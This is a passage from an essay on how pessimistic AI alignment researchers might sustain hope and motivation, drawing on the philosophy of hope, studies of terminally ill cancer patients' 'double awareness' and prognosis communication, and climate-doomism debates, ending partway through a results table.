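Alignment research differs from these tasks in ways that could make optimism either more useful or more harmful. Someone looking for Waldo knows at once when she has found him, but an alignment researcher may wait years to learn whether a method works on systems much more capable than those she can test today. Her early failures are therefore weak evidence, and if researchers drop every approach after one bad year, they will miss the ones that need three. In the Waldo task, participants who expected to do well searched for about 20% longer. If confidence had a similar effect over a career, it might help more than it did in that task, but a few minutes of searching is very little evidence for this.

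Slow feedback also removes what usually corrects an optimist, such as a student's exam results or an inventor running out of money. The Canadian inventors could consult a program that had almost always been right when it rated an invention hopeless, but no assessor has a comparable record of predicting whether an alignment method will work. The Mastermind players misread their clues even though they got new ones after every guess. With slower feedback, an alignment researcher could keep overrating her method until a company relies on it.

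In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people are more careful to be accurate when they personally have more to lose, so the harm extinction would do to everyone else doesn't make them more careful. Suppose a researcher's comforting mistake about a safety test raises the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point. Her own risk of death rises by 1 in 10,000, which she might well accept in return for years of feeling hopeful about her work. Across the world's population, the same mistake causes about 800,000 deaths in expectation.

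## What is hope without optimism?

A researcher who gives alignment a 5% chance of success may do better to keep that estimate and find her motivation elsewhere. Hope is an obvious source, because a person can hope for something without expecting it. On what philosophers call the standard account, a person hopes for an outcome if she desires it and believes it is possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) notes that nearly every version of this account lets people hope for things they consider extremely improbable.

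The standard account seems to leave something out, though. Andy and Red are prisoners in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, and philosophers stipulate that they want to escape equally badly and agree about their chances. *Hope and Agency* describes both men as accepting that escape is possible and that the chance is only one in a thousand, but Red stresses the low odds while Andy stresses the possibility. Andy hopes and Red despairs, even though both should accept the same bets on an escape. Something other than a higher credence keeps Andy going, so a pessimist about AI could in principle have it too.

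### What Andy has and Red lacks

In *Coping*, Bovens (2021) thinks hope requires mental imagery as well as desire and a belief that the outcome is possible. He describes a Lana Del Rey fan who would love to see the singer perform nearby and knows it could happen, but hardly thinks about it. She isn't hoping for a concert yet, but she would be if she spent time picturing the stage and deciding whom to take. Bovens thinks such picturing gives people a rest from their troubles, keeps them focused on what they hope for and leads them to look for ways of achieving it.

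Picturing a good outcome need not change how likely the hoper thinks it is. But Bovens warns that hoping makes wishful thinking harder to resist, and suggests two reasons. Vivid images make it harder to tell fantasy from fact, as when people can't tell a childhood memory from a family story. Hope also improves the odds of some things, such as jumping across a creek, so people assume it improves the odds of things it can't affect, such as sunshine for a picnic. A researcher makes the same mistake if she goes from "I will finish this experiment" to "we will survive."

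In Oettingen's experiments, pleasant daydreams left people with less energy, which is a reason to doubt that mental images alone strengthen resolve. Red could also picture freedom as vividly as Andy does and find it a torment. For this reason, Chignell (2022), in *The Focus Theory of Hope*, proposes a kind of attention instead of mental images. Andy tends to focus on escape as possible, without the poor odds overwhelming that thought, while Red focuses on how improbable it is.

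In *The nature of hope*, Ariel Meirav argues that hope involves an attitude to some external factor on which the outcome depends, such as nature, fate or God. People hope if they see that factor as good and despair if they don't. This fits two of the people in *fighting without hope*. Bob is proud of his colleagues even though he gives their plan less than a 10% chance of working. Carol gives her plan similar odds, but she is disappointed in herself and perhaps in her colleagues or her whole civilization. Bob and Carol could agree about every probability and still disagree about whether the people they depend on deserve admiration.

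Meirav's addition is hard to separate from credence. If Carol learned that AI companies were more careful than she had thought, she would feel better, but she would also have evidence that catastrophe was less likely. The account also has trouble with people who hope to win a lottery without thinking luck is good, or who hope for justice under a government they consider wicked.

### Acting as if the odds were good

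Philip Pettit's account comes closest to recommending pretence. In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, Pettit (2004) begins with the common advice that a homeowner who has agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder should plan as if the work will cost $110,000. She needn't believe the higher figure. She sets her belief aside when she chooses furnishings, so that she is prepared for an overrun, and she doesn't rethink the budget whenever the price of materials changes.

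Pettit thinks that someone who would lose heart at her own estimate of the odds can act as if the outcome she wants were going to happen, or at least had a good chance. He calls this cognitive resolve. Many people find a 10% chance so depressing that they stop trying, which lowers the chance further. By acting as if the prospect were good, they can give success "the 10 percent chance it really has." It also keeps them from losing and regaining heart with every piece of news.

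Pettit says this involves no self-deception, though it sounds as if it does. The hoper can openly admit what the evidence suggests and explain why she isn't going by it for now. The homeowner isn't deceiving herself either when she trusts her builder and budgets for an overrun. Both engage in some make-believe, but neither has to believe anything false.

This reply seems right about belief, but leaving a credence unchanged isn't enough if the person ignores it when deciding. Suppose the expedition leader still believes she has a 10% chance of reaching the summit, but chooses her route as if it were 40%. She will pass up the lower peak, worth a safe 20, just as she would if she had deceived herself. Pettit also allows a hoper to ask her friends not to take her through the evidence, because her hope might not survive it. She may be honest with herself about this and still miss a warning she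 needs.

Acting on a false assumption can do more harm in safety research than in the building example. A homeowner whose caution proves unnecessary has $10,000 left over, but if a researcher acts as if her safety method works and it doesn't, other people may be hurt. She can avoid much of this danger by choosing her projects according to the odds she actually believes and using cognitive resolve only to keep working on them.

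*Hope and Agency* questions whether cognitive resolve is hope. Budgeting an extra 10% is easy because only money is at stake. Someone in a hospital waiting room during an operation that will probably fail may hope desperately but be unable to set the odds aside and plan for success. The paper argues that hope includes a sense that the outcome is partly out of one's hands, and the anxiety that comes with this, both of which Pettit's hoper tries to overcome. That may be a good objection to his definition, but a researcher who needs to get to work could use his method whether or not it counts as hope.

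### What the odds permit

Adrienne Martin's account stays closer to the real odds. Her book *How We Hope* (2014), which Stonestreet reviewed, begins with two patients, Alan and Bess, in a trial of a drug that has a 1% chance of helping them. They want a cure equally badly. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says the slim chance motivates her. Martin thinks Bess takes the 1% chance as permission to treat her desire for a cure as a reason to make plans, imagine recovering and feel cheerful. The evidence settles how likely the drug is to help, but whether that chance justifies these responses is a practical question that depends on her other aims.

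Martin objects to Pettit that hopeful people don't usually act as if their chances were better than they are. They take the chances as they are and consider them good enough to try. This is the clearest way of leaving credence alone, since the hoper uses her actual estimate to decide what she may do, and her answer can differ between activities. With a 10% chance, the leader may climb, since the climb is worthwhile at anything above 4%, and perhaps daydream a little about the last ridge, but she may not spend the prize money before she sets off.

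Martin thinks people can take this view of the odds because it would be useful, much as someone can decide to see an abstract painting as a landscape. *Hope and Agency* argues that most things are less flexible. Nobody could see the duck-rabbit, a drawing that looks like either animal, as a lamp post, even for a million dollars. Someone who knows she is looking on the bright side only to avoid despair may also stop trusting what she sees. This is a serious problem for Bess if she has no other reason to stay cheerful, but less serious for the leader, because the climb has a positive expected value whether or not thinking about it makes her feel better.

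### Hoping without being hopeful

Perhaps Red hopes to escape too, but isn't hopeful about it. Cardiff University's *On Hope and Despair (Part I)* (2024) gives the example of a student who is unprepared for a surprise quiz. She can say without contradiction that she hopes to pass but doesn't feel hopeful about it. Bovens similarly describes how someone at the bedside of a gravely ill relative may stop assuming that all will be well, yet still want a recovery, think it possible and picture it.

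If this is right, the standard account may describe hoping well enough, and some of the proposed additions may instead describe being hopeful. Cardiff University's *On Hope and Despair (Part II)* (2024) even argues that despairing of an outcome requires hoping for it. A person who didn't want the outcome, or thought it impossible, would have nothing to be unhopeful about. The essay reserves "hopelessness" for people who have stopped hoping altogether.

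Someone who thinks extinction is certain needs evidence that survival is possible. A researcher who despairs at a 5% chance of survival already believes that, so telling her "there's still a chance" adds nothing. The essay suggests helping people like her see new ways survival could happen.

Hearing about a promising method she hadn't considered may give the researcher new evidence, so her credence in success should probably rise a little. If a colleague vividly describes a method she had already taken into account, she may become more hopeful, but she has no reason to change her estimate.

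### Hope when the worst seems likely

In *Hope Without Optimism* (2015), the literary critic Terry Eagleton defends hope by attacking optimism. He treats optimism as largely a matter of temperament, and therefore no guide to how things will turn out. Hope, in his view, needs reasons and has to take the possibility of tragedy seriously. He also thinks optimists tend to be conservative, because people who trust the future usually expect it to grow out of the present, while people who see their situation as critical also see the need to change it. This seems too sweeping, since many start-up founders are optimists who want to change a great deal. But it gives pessimists a good answer to anyone who thinks a bleak forecast must lead to giving up.

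The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a more extreme case in *Radical Hope* (2006). Plenty Coups was a chief of the Crow, a Native American people. Their way of life depended on hunting and war with other tribes, and it became impossible as settlers took over the land. When he was young, Plenty Coups had a vision of a chickadee, a small bird that listens well. *Hope and Agency* points out that the vision confirmed that disaster was coming and advised him to listen and learn. He went on to hope for a good life for his people even though he couldn't imagine what it would be like.

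Martin argues that radical hope is hard to disappoint. Nobody can say what the hoped-for future would look like, so no event can clearly count against it. This also makes it a poor guide to which plans are working. Radical hope depends on people surviving to live a new kind of life, so it might help someone who expects AI to end every career and institution they value, but it has much less to offer someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

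The hope in Mara van der Lugt's *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) depends less on the future turning out well. According to The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead*, she draws on Albert Camus, a French writer who took part in the resistance to the Nazis. She finds in his work the idea that people owe it to one another to prevent suffering as best they can, even without confidence in victory. Her hopeful pessimist expects nothing from her efforts except the knowledge that she has done her moral duty, but stays open to the possibility that things will get better because the future is uncertain. A researcher with this attitude would still have her reason to work if her estimate fell from 10% to 5%.

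### Changing a feeling without changing the forecast

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* applies similar ideas to AI. Ruby, who wrote it, compares expecting doom to having a terminally ill loved one, except that everybody has the illness. Ruby refuses any comfort that works by changing a belief, including faith in plans that don't make sense and hope based on the thought that "there's a chance."

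Ruby accepts changing a painful feeling by making one's beliefs more accurate or by changing the situation that causes it. It isn't legitimate to move a belief towards falsehood, or to direct attention in a way that makes one worse at dealing with the problem. Keeping a gratitude journal is harmless because it draws attention to good things without hiding the bad ones, whereas an addictive video game can make someone forget the bad ones. By this test, Andy may focus on the possibility of escape as long as he still notices the guards.

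When neither legitimate method is enough, which is often, Ruby recommends making room for the feeling: accepting that one feels grief without accepting the catastrophe that causes it. People can feel more than one thing at once, so grief needn't stop them from enjoying a meal or an afternoon with their child. In Ruby's experience, fighting the feeling makes it worse, and it often recedes for a while when left alone.

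Ruby's refusal to take comfort from a small chance is in slight tension with the essay's advice about work. Ruby keeps working partly because a good outcome might have a 3% or 5% chance, and calls this "creating space for miracles." The two positions are consistent if a small chance can be a reason to act without being a source of comfort, but many people probably can't separate the two. Ruby recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. Some people who say 3% may therefore feel at gut level that the chance is much higher, which would make them more optimistic than their stated forecast.

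### Carol and existential hope

Carol shows that people can work without any such comfort. She has poor odds and feels bad about them, but works hard anyway. She may do it out of habit, to impress her friends or because she has something to protect. On the standard account she still hopes, since she wants her plan to succeed and gives it some chance, but she lacks hopefulness.

One reader of *fighting without hope* praises older, tragic stories in which the hero gets up after a defeat and still loses. The reader also argues that stubborn commitment is practical, because people can talk themselves into despair through biased reasoning, and commitment keeps them working until they learn more or a new strategy appears.

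Another reader's model of the world gives success a chance below 1%, but they find something close to hope in not trusting the model very much. Their credence should already include this doubt. If they are 90% sure of a model that gives a 1% chance, and the alternatives give 20%, their overall credence should be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. They can't then count the doubt again as a further reason to expect success.

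Advocates of "existential hope" try to give people a future worth wanting. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed the term in 2015 as a counterpart to existential risk, meaning the chance of an event that would make the expected value of the future much greater. SJ Beard defended existential hope in a 2025 book. A detailed picture of a good future might help people find routes to it, as Bovens suggests. In *Imagining Out of Hope*, Humbert-Droz and Vazard (2023) argue that a justified hope constrains what people imagine, so that they can learn from what they imagine and plan with it.

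A pessimist can have existential hope too, but the probability she gives to what she hopes for must be consistent with her forecast. Suppose the researcher gives humanity a 5% chance of survival and hopes for a discovery that would raise it to 50%. She can give that discovery at most a 10% chance. A 20% chance would imply at least a 0.2 × 50% = 10% chance of survival, twice her estimate.

Habit and friendship probably motivate Carol more reliably than existential hope would when the news is bad, because they don't depend on the forecast. But they give her little help in choosing what to work on. She could be just as loyal to a useless project as to a good one, whereas someone with a clear picture of a good future can at least ask whether a project leads there.

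### Is hope reasonable at 3%?

Someone can hope at 3% and still give the right figure whenever anyone asks, so it is unfair to accuse them of refusing to look at the other 97%. But a habit of hopeful attention may distort their next estimate, as it can for a climber who thinks only about her next hold. Even a small distortion can matter at low odds. If the leader's real chance is 3% and she comes to think it is 6%, she will go on a climb that isn't worth attempting. Despair can distort estimates too. Someone like Red, who dwells on how unlikely escape is, could easily round one in a thousand down to zero.

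Hope can also make people act with less urgency. Bovens points out that peasants who hope for a better harvest next year don't revolt, and that someone who hopes a mark on their skin is harmless may not get it checked. The Irish Times makes a similar complaint about people who hope that technology will solve climate change. In these cases, people hope for a good outcome that requires no effort from them. A researcher who puts the chance of survival at 3%, and hopes that her own work will contribute to it, has less reason to be complacent. But hope can be comforting even when her estimate is accurate, and she might enjoy picturing a safe future so much that she puts off telling her employer that its new system is dangerous.

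Red could reply that despair is just as rational as hope. He is right as far as the evidence goes, because he and Andy agree about the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a few philosophers think hope is rational only above some minimum probability. Most philosophers who discuss the practical side of hope judge it by whether it helps people achieve their aims. By that standard, hope isn't always better than despair. At 10%, the climb is worth 6 to the leader, so she loses 6 if despair keeps her at home. At 3%, the climb is worth 0.03 × 96 + 0.97 × (−4) = −1, so she would be better off at home, even if only despair kept her there.

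Preventing extinction matters so much that working on it usually makes sense even at 3%, provided the work can change the odds. Despair protects people from disappointment, and Bovens thinks that losing something we have pictured hurts more than never having pictured it. But if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to feel disappointed. Despair can therefore only soften the bad news along the way, and it does harm if it stops someone from doing useful work.

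Even so, the researcher may not be able to hope just because it would be useful. *Hope and Agency* quotes the philosophers Segal and Textor, who observe that offering someone a million pounds to hope that an asteroid will miss the earth might not make them hope. Chignell thinks people have at least some control, since it makes sense to tell a woman who can't get rid of a cruel desire that she shouldn't hope to act on it. Both views are plausible if people can partly control their attention but not the feeling that follows. The researcher can focus on a step she could take this month and see whether she becomes more hopeful. If she doesn't, she can still take the step, as Carol would.

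## How do terminally ill people live with both prognosis and hope?

People with incurable cancer live with a forecast they would rather not believe, and doctors have studied them far more closely than anyone has studied pessimists about AI. In 2008 Gary Rodin and Camilla Zimmermann, who work with cancer patients in Toronto, wrote about a state called *double awareness*. *“Double awareness” in psychotherapy for patients living with advanced cancer*, by Colosimo, Nissim and colleagues, defines it as the capacity to be engaged in the world while preparing for impending death. A patient with double awareness might sign her will and choose new curtains on the same day, caring about the curtains without expecting to live long enough to see them fade.

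### Two paths at once

*Double awareness* (Burgers, van den Bent and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 46 people in the Netherlands who had developed cancer as young adults and had no reasonable hope of a cure. It describes them as walking on two paths at once, one concerned with living and the other with dying early. One man with a brain tumor asks himself what he would decide if he didn't have it, and then what he will decide given that he does. Another man's doctor told him it was too soon to think about euthanasia, but he discussed it with his general practitioner a week and a half later. He compares the plan to something on a bookshelf that he can take down when he needs it. Many patients could stop thinking about such matters for a while once they had arranged them.

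Double awareness differs from denial because the patient knows the prognosis and acts on it. It also differs from what the psychiatrist Avery Weisman called "middle knowledge," though the two can look alike from the outside. People with middle knowledge acknowledge death, and even prepare for it, while still denying that they are in mortal danger.

In *Navigating Difficult Waters*, Omlin and Nestor describe their patient Mark, whose rare testicular cancer had spread to his liver. Expecting to die very soon, he planned his funeral, finalized his will and surprised himself with how well he coped. Then treatment stopped the cancer for a time, and he became more depressed. He had no unfinished business left, and the extra time felt "like a heavy weight." He had accepted death so completely that he had no plan for living. A second stay at a rehabilitation clinic, with psychiatric support and art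 therapy, helped him take an interest in life again while he continued preparing to die. Omlin and Nestor count this state as double awareness.

A patient can have double awareness even if her mood changes. Burgers and her colleagues think a hospital appointment or a change in the disease can move a patient from one path to the other. With double awareness, mostly her attention changes from day to day, and she could still give her prognosis correctly on a good day. Someone who is only swinging between moods may be sure of a cure one day and sure that all is lost the next.

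Patients don't always keep hope and belief this separate. One woman in the Dutch study says aloud in her daily meditation that she believes she will be cured, and the more often she says it, the more she believes it. This is closer to Soares's compartments than to hoping while keeping an honest estimate of the odds. Burgers and her colleagues also found that some patients never reach double awareness, and that others refuse to learn their prognosis because they fear organizing their lives around a date of death.

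### What CALM does

Rodin and his colleagues developed a short course of psychotherapy called Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully, or CALM, for people with advanced cancer who probably have at least a year to live. Most patients have three to six sessions of 45 to 60 minutes over three to six months, and may bring their main caregiver to some of them. Therapist and patient cover four subjects, giving each as much time as the patient needs:

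- controlling symptoms and dealing with doctors
- changes in the patient's sense of self and close relationships
- meaning and purpose
- the future, hope and death

The last subject includes the balance between living and dying, according to *Testing the Treatment Integrity of the Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully*. A therapist might help someone like Mark decide what to do with an unexpected year and how to prepare for death.

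In *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, Rodin, Lo and colleagues (2018) tested CALM therapy on 305 patients at a cancer center in Toronto. They randomly assigned 151 to CALM plus usual care and 154 to usual care alone, which seldom included psychotherapy. Their main measure was the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. CALM patients scored 1.09 points lower than the others after three months and 1.29 points lower after six (0.23 and 0.29 of a standard deviation). They also felt better prepared for the end of life at six months. Spiritual well-being didn't differ significantly between the groups, as *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* points out.

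The average difference is small, partly because many patients weren't depressed to begin with and had little room to improve. Among those with marked symptoms at the start, CALM patients had about three times the odds of improving by at least 5 points in six months, which the researchers considered the smallest clinically important change. CALM also reduced distress about death by 0.68 standard deviations at six months in patients who began with a moderate amount of it, but had no such effect on those who began with the least or the most. Rodin and his colleagues suggest that the most frightened patients may be too overwhelmed to talk about dying.

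Everyone in the trial knew who was getting the therapy, and the comparison group had no equivalent time with a therapist. So the benefit may have come from several hours with a sympathetic professional rather than from anything particular to CALM. *Efficacy of a brief manualized intervention Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)* describes a stricter German trial, designed to give the comparison group another supportive therapy. *Effectiveness of Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully Therapy on Health‐Related Outcomes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 trials with 1,284 patients, and its figures show no clear advantage for CALM on depression in the German trial.

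Across all the trials that measured depression, Zhang and colleagues found a sizable average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as low, and the results varied widely. Three trials that used one questionnaire showed an average benefit of 1.33, while the two that used the PHQ-9 showed only 0.13, which wasn't statistically significant. CALM probably helps some patients, but these results don't establish that double awareness is the reason.

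### What patients believe about a cure

*Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano et al., 2012) reports a survey of 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy might give these patients extra weeks or months, but it had essentially no chance of curing them. When asked how likely a cure was, 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients gave an answer other than "not at all likely."

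Weeks and her colleagues also counted patients who answered "a little likely" or "don't know," or who refused to answer, so these figures don't show how many expected a cure. Some patients may also have known the truth but preferred not to tell an interviewer. Still, the misunderstanding seems to have lasted. In *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, a study of 986 patients between 2020 and 2023, 74% were wrong about whether treatment could cure them.

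In the survey by Weeks and her colleagues, patients who gave their doctors top marks for communication had nearly twice the odds of an inaccurate answer compared with patients who gave low marks. Either doctors who leave room for false hope seem like better communicators, or hopeful patients rate their doctors more generously. The more recent study also found that patients with more optimistic expectations were more satisfied with their oncologists.

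A small mistake about the chance of a cure can change a patient's decision. Weeks and her colleagues cite research in which patients would accept a toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, but would refuse the same treatment if it would substantially extend their lives without curing them. If such a patient believes her chance of a cure is 1% when it is 0%, she may spend her last months in a treatment she would otherwise have refused.

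van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, cite studies linking a mistaken prognosis to aggressive treatment near death, and an accurate one to a preference for comfort care. This isn't proof that the mistake leads to the treatment, since a patient determined to fight may both choose more treatment and hear her doctor's words more hopefully. But interviews in *The Facilitating Role of Chemotherapy in the Palliative Phase of Cancer* suggest how knowledge could matter. Patients who knew they were dying thought about when treatment would stop being worth its side effects. One planned to make that decision himself or herself when the time came. Others avoided the subject of death altogether.

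### Hoping for the best and preparing for the worst

Doctors often advise patients to hope for the best and prepare for the worst. This is easy when preparing takes little effort, since a patient who writes a will and then recovers has spent only an afternoon on it. It is much harder when she must choose between another round of chemotherapy and going home, because she needs to know the odds to make that choice.

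One way to follow the advice is to give several possible outcomes instead of a single figure. In a study by Kiely and colleagues that van der Velden's team reviewed, 505 people, most of whom had had cancer, compared two ways of presenting life expectancy. One gave the median survival time, and the other gave a worst case (the shortest-lived 5–10% of patients), a typical range (the middle half) and a best case (the longest-lived 5–10%). Of the participants, 68% said the three cases would convey hope, compared with 44% for the median. Participants were also more likely to think the three cases would help with planning (88% compared with 70%) and less likely to think they would be upsetting.

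The participants were judging written examples, so they might react differently to figures about their own deaths. But the method has a big advantage, which is that nobody has to distort the forecast. The patient can hope to be in the luckiest tenth and prepare to be in the unluckiest, because the doctor's forecast includes both possibilities.

### What happens when doctors tell the truth

Many doctors fear that a frank prognosis will destroy a patient's hope. In one study cited by *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (2026), doctors said they would give a frank estimate only 37% of the time even if the patient asked for one. The paper also describes recordings in which doctors brought up death mostly to persuade reluctant patients to accept treatment. Those doctors decided when to mention the prognosis based on its effect on the patient, much as a research leader might with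 P(doom).

Discussing prognosis doesn't seem to damage patients' trust in their doctors. In a 2015 study of 590 patients by Enzinger and colleagues, those who recalled a doctor giving them a life expectancy estimated their own more accurately, and their relationship with the doctor was no worse. In a 2018 study, Fenton and colleagues recorded consultations with 265 patients. Patients whose consultations included more discussion of prognosis reported a stronger alliance with their oncologist three months later, though a second measure of the relationship didn't change.

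The effects on distress are less clear. Enzinger's team found no significant link between a frank prognosis and depression, but their results were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of major depression to four times the odds. Rumpold and colleagues let 50 patients with lung cancer choose how much to hear. Those who asked for their prognosis were more distressed afterwards than those who didn't, but not more anxious or less satisfied. Some immediate distress seems a natural response to such news, so it doesn't in itself mean the doctor was wrong to give it.

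Pérez-Cruz, San Martín and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reason for caution in *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients*. They surveyed 201 palliative care patients in Chile, of whom 51% knew that their cancer was incurable. These patients were more depressed and more distressed overall than the rest, though not significantly more anxious. The survey can't show that the knowledge caused the depression. Patients who knew were also almost twice as likely to say they felt very sick, and severe illness could make patients both more depressed and harder to mislead. Distressed patients may also ask more questions, and so learn that their cancer is incurable. By contrast, *Psychological assessment and the role of the psychologist in early palliative care* (2024) found no relationship between awareness and psychological symptoms in about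 750 Italian patients.

The Chilean survey also shows that such knowledge can be incomplete. A quarter of the patients who said their cancer was incurable also said the goal of their treatment was to get rid of it.

How a doctor breaks the news seems to affect hope. Hagerty and colleagues asked 126 people with incurable cancer what a doctor could do to give them hope. Most chose offering the latest treatment, promising to control their pain and occasionally joking. Doctors who used euphemisms or seemed nervous took hope away. The patients split almost evenly over whether hearing survival statistics was hopeful, not hopeful or neutral. In an experiment by van Vliet and colleagues, 104 women, about half of whom had had breast cancer, watched videos of a doctor giving bad news. Hearing explicit figures made them less uncertain but no more anxious, and hearing the doctor promise not to abandon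 the patient made them less anxious.

Some patients find hope in the uncertainty of their prognosis, according to the 2026 review *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness*. Doctors know this and sometimes stress uncertainty to encourage false hope.

### A prognosis for everyone

Ruby's comparison of AI doom to a terminal illness describes the grief well, but the researcher's forecast rests on weaker evidence than a patient's. A doctor draws on the records of many people with the same disease. The researcher has no such records behind her 5%, which could change a great deal if a single disputed argument failed. She can still borrow the practice of describing best, typical and worst cases, but hers will be guesses.

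She therefore has even less reason than Mark to put her affairs in order and wait. Someone who expects catastrophe by 2030, and so lets her friendships lapse and spends her savings, may find herself in 2035 with nothing to do and nobody to spend time with. Almost half of the young Dutch patients tried to make the choices they would have made if they were healthy, so that they wouldn't regret those choices if they lived longer. The researcher can do the same in her private life without giving up much.

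A patient usually can't do much about her tumor, so a therapist can help her accept it without making it more dangerous. The researcher's work might slightly change the odds of extinction, which would become more likely if enough people like her made peace with it. She can accept her grief, as Ruby suggests, but she shouldn't treat the outcome as settled. The CALM trials don't show whether double awareness would improve her work, because they measured how patients felt and not what they accomplished. A patient may also reasonably refuse to hear her own prognosis, but a researcher who advises a company on whether to release an AI system has no such right, because other people will bear the consequences.

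Extinction also removes much of what dying people prepare for. They write wills, provide for their children and plan funerals because others will outlive them. Part of the improvement in the Toronto trial was in this kind of preparation, since the questionnaire included questions about whether the patient's family was ready and the finances were in order. The researcher can prepare for disasters that leave survivors, but if AI kills everyone there will be no heirs, and she is left with whatever is worth doing for its own sake. The Dutch patients had plenty of examples, such as marrying sooner, seeing more of their families and walking the dog when the sun was out.

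The findings on honesty probably carry over best, because they concern how people take bad news from someone they depend on. A research leader who tells new recruits her real P(doom) may upset them, but the cancer studies give her little reason to think they will stop trusting her. She can't promise to control the pain, and unlike most oncologists, she shares the prognosis she is giving. But she can avoid euphemisms, explain how she reached her figure and promise to keep working with them. Their gratitude wouldn't prove that they understood, since the patients who rated their doctors most highly were often the ones who had misunderstood. She would learn more by asking them a week later what they think the odds are.

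## What has climate politics learned about doom messages and action?

Climate scientists and campaigners have argued for years about whether a frank forecast of disaster makes the public act or give up. *Can you picture it?* (Troy, 2025) describes the debate as still active. Some researchers warn that frightening messages make people feel helpless, while others think that people who lose sight of the threat become complacent.

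### Who thinks it is too late

*Climate doomism* is the belief that it is too late to prevent catastrophic warming. Its best-known critic, the climate scientist Michael Mann, argues in Harvard Gazette's *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024) that the science doesn't justify doomism, and that doomism could lead people to do nothing. Some doomers believe, for instance, that methane from thawing permafrost has already made extinction-level warming unavoidable, but Mann says the evidence is against them. He adds that polluters and oil states encourage doomism because it sidelines the people most likely to campaign against them. That might explain why doomism spreads, but it doesn't show that doomism is false.

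Mann also attacks what he calls soft doomism, the view that cutting emissions won't be enough to prevent disaster. In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, Mann and Hotez (2025) count two eminent climate scientists, Kevin Anderson and James Hansen, among the soft doomists. Doomers accuse Mann of peddling "hopium," a hope that soothes people like a drug. In *The Manichean Mann*, Hulme (2021) complains that Mann treats anyone who disagrees with him as an enemy.

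Hansen wrote in late 2023 that the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C was dead. A few months later, Mann said it was still within reach because the remaining obstacles were entirely political. Mann and Hotez object that Hansen confuses pessimism about policy with claims about physics. But a forecast has to include both policy and physics, and a physically possible target can still be very unlikely to be met. Then 2024 became the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. One year doesn't settle whether the target has been missed, since it refers to a long-term average, but Hansen's pessimism now looks more accurate than Mann's optimism.

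In *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, the novelist Franzen (2019) asked people to admit that they can't prevent a climate catastrophe. He could not imagine a future in which the world kept warming below two degrees. He still wants to cut emissions, because even half measures might prevent a hurricane or bring a few years of stability. But he would put more money into preparing for disasters and more effort into local causes that people can win. Some activists fear that admitting this would discourage everyone. Franzen compares them to religious leaders who think nobody will behave well without the promise of heaven. According to KQED's *Jonathan Franzen Says It's Too Late for Us on Climate Change*, climate scientists quickly disputed his reading of the science.

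Bendell (2018), in *Deep adaptation*, went further and told sustainability professionals that near-term social collapse was inevitable. In a 2020 revision, he conceded that he hadn't proved this. He recalls many people telling him that it can't be too late, because if it were, they wouldn't find the energy to keep working for change. They are letting their motivation decide their credence. Bendell makes a similar complaint about Mann and others, who warned that "The Uninhabitable Earth," David Wallace-Wells's alarming 2017 article in *New York* magazine, would spread hopelessness. Bendell thinks they should have asked whether it was accurate. This is a little unfair to Mann, who also objects to doomism on scientific grounds.

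In *Address at World Economic Forum*, the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg (2019) told her audience at Davos, "I don't want you to be hopeful. I want you to panic." Three months later, in *Speech at the European Parliament*, Thunberg (2019) granted that panic is usually a terrible idea, but thought that a burning house calls for some. She also said it wasn't too late to act. There is some support for combining fear with advice on what to do. Rode and Ditto (2021) cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which frightening messages changed people's attitudes, especially when the messages also explained what would help.

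None of these people recommends giving up. Franzen and Bendell expect failure but still see plenty worth doing, so Mann's charge about inaction best fits a smaller group who think nothing anyone does will make a difference.

### The 63-country test

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared a doom message with ten other ways of motivating people. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

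People in the doom group rated their emotions about climate change, read about its consequences alongside pictures, and rated their emotions again. They read that if they were mainly worried about starving polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible." Much of the text's wording closely follows the opening of Wallace-Wells's article, so the experiment partly tested the message Mann and Bendell had disagreed about.

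Everyone then rated how accurate they found four statements about climate change and how strongly they supported nine policies. Those who used social media said whether they would share a fact about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions. Finally, participants could plant up to eight real trees by doing a tedious task, which measured their willingness to make an effort. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

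| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel close to home (+2.3%) | Somewhere between none and +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to a future generation (+2.6%) | No loss on average, but a loss among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share | The doom message (+12.1%) | +12.1% |
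| Trees planted | None beat the control group | Fewer trees |

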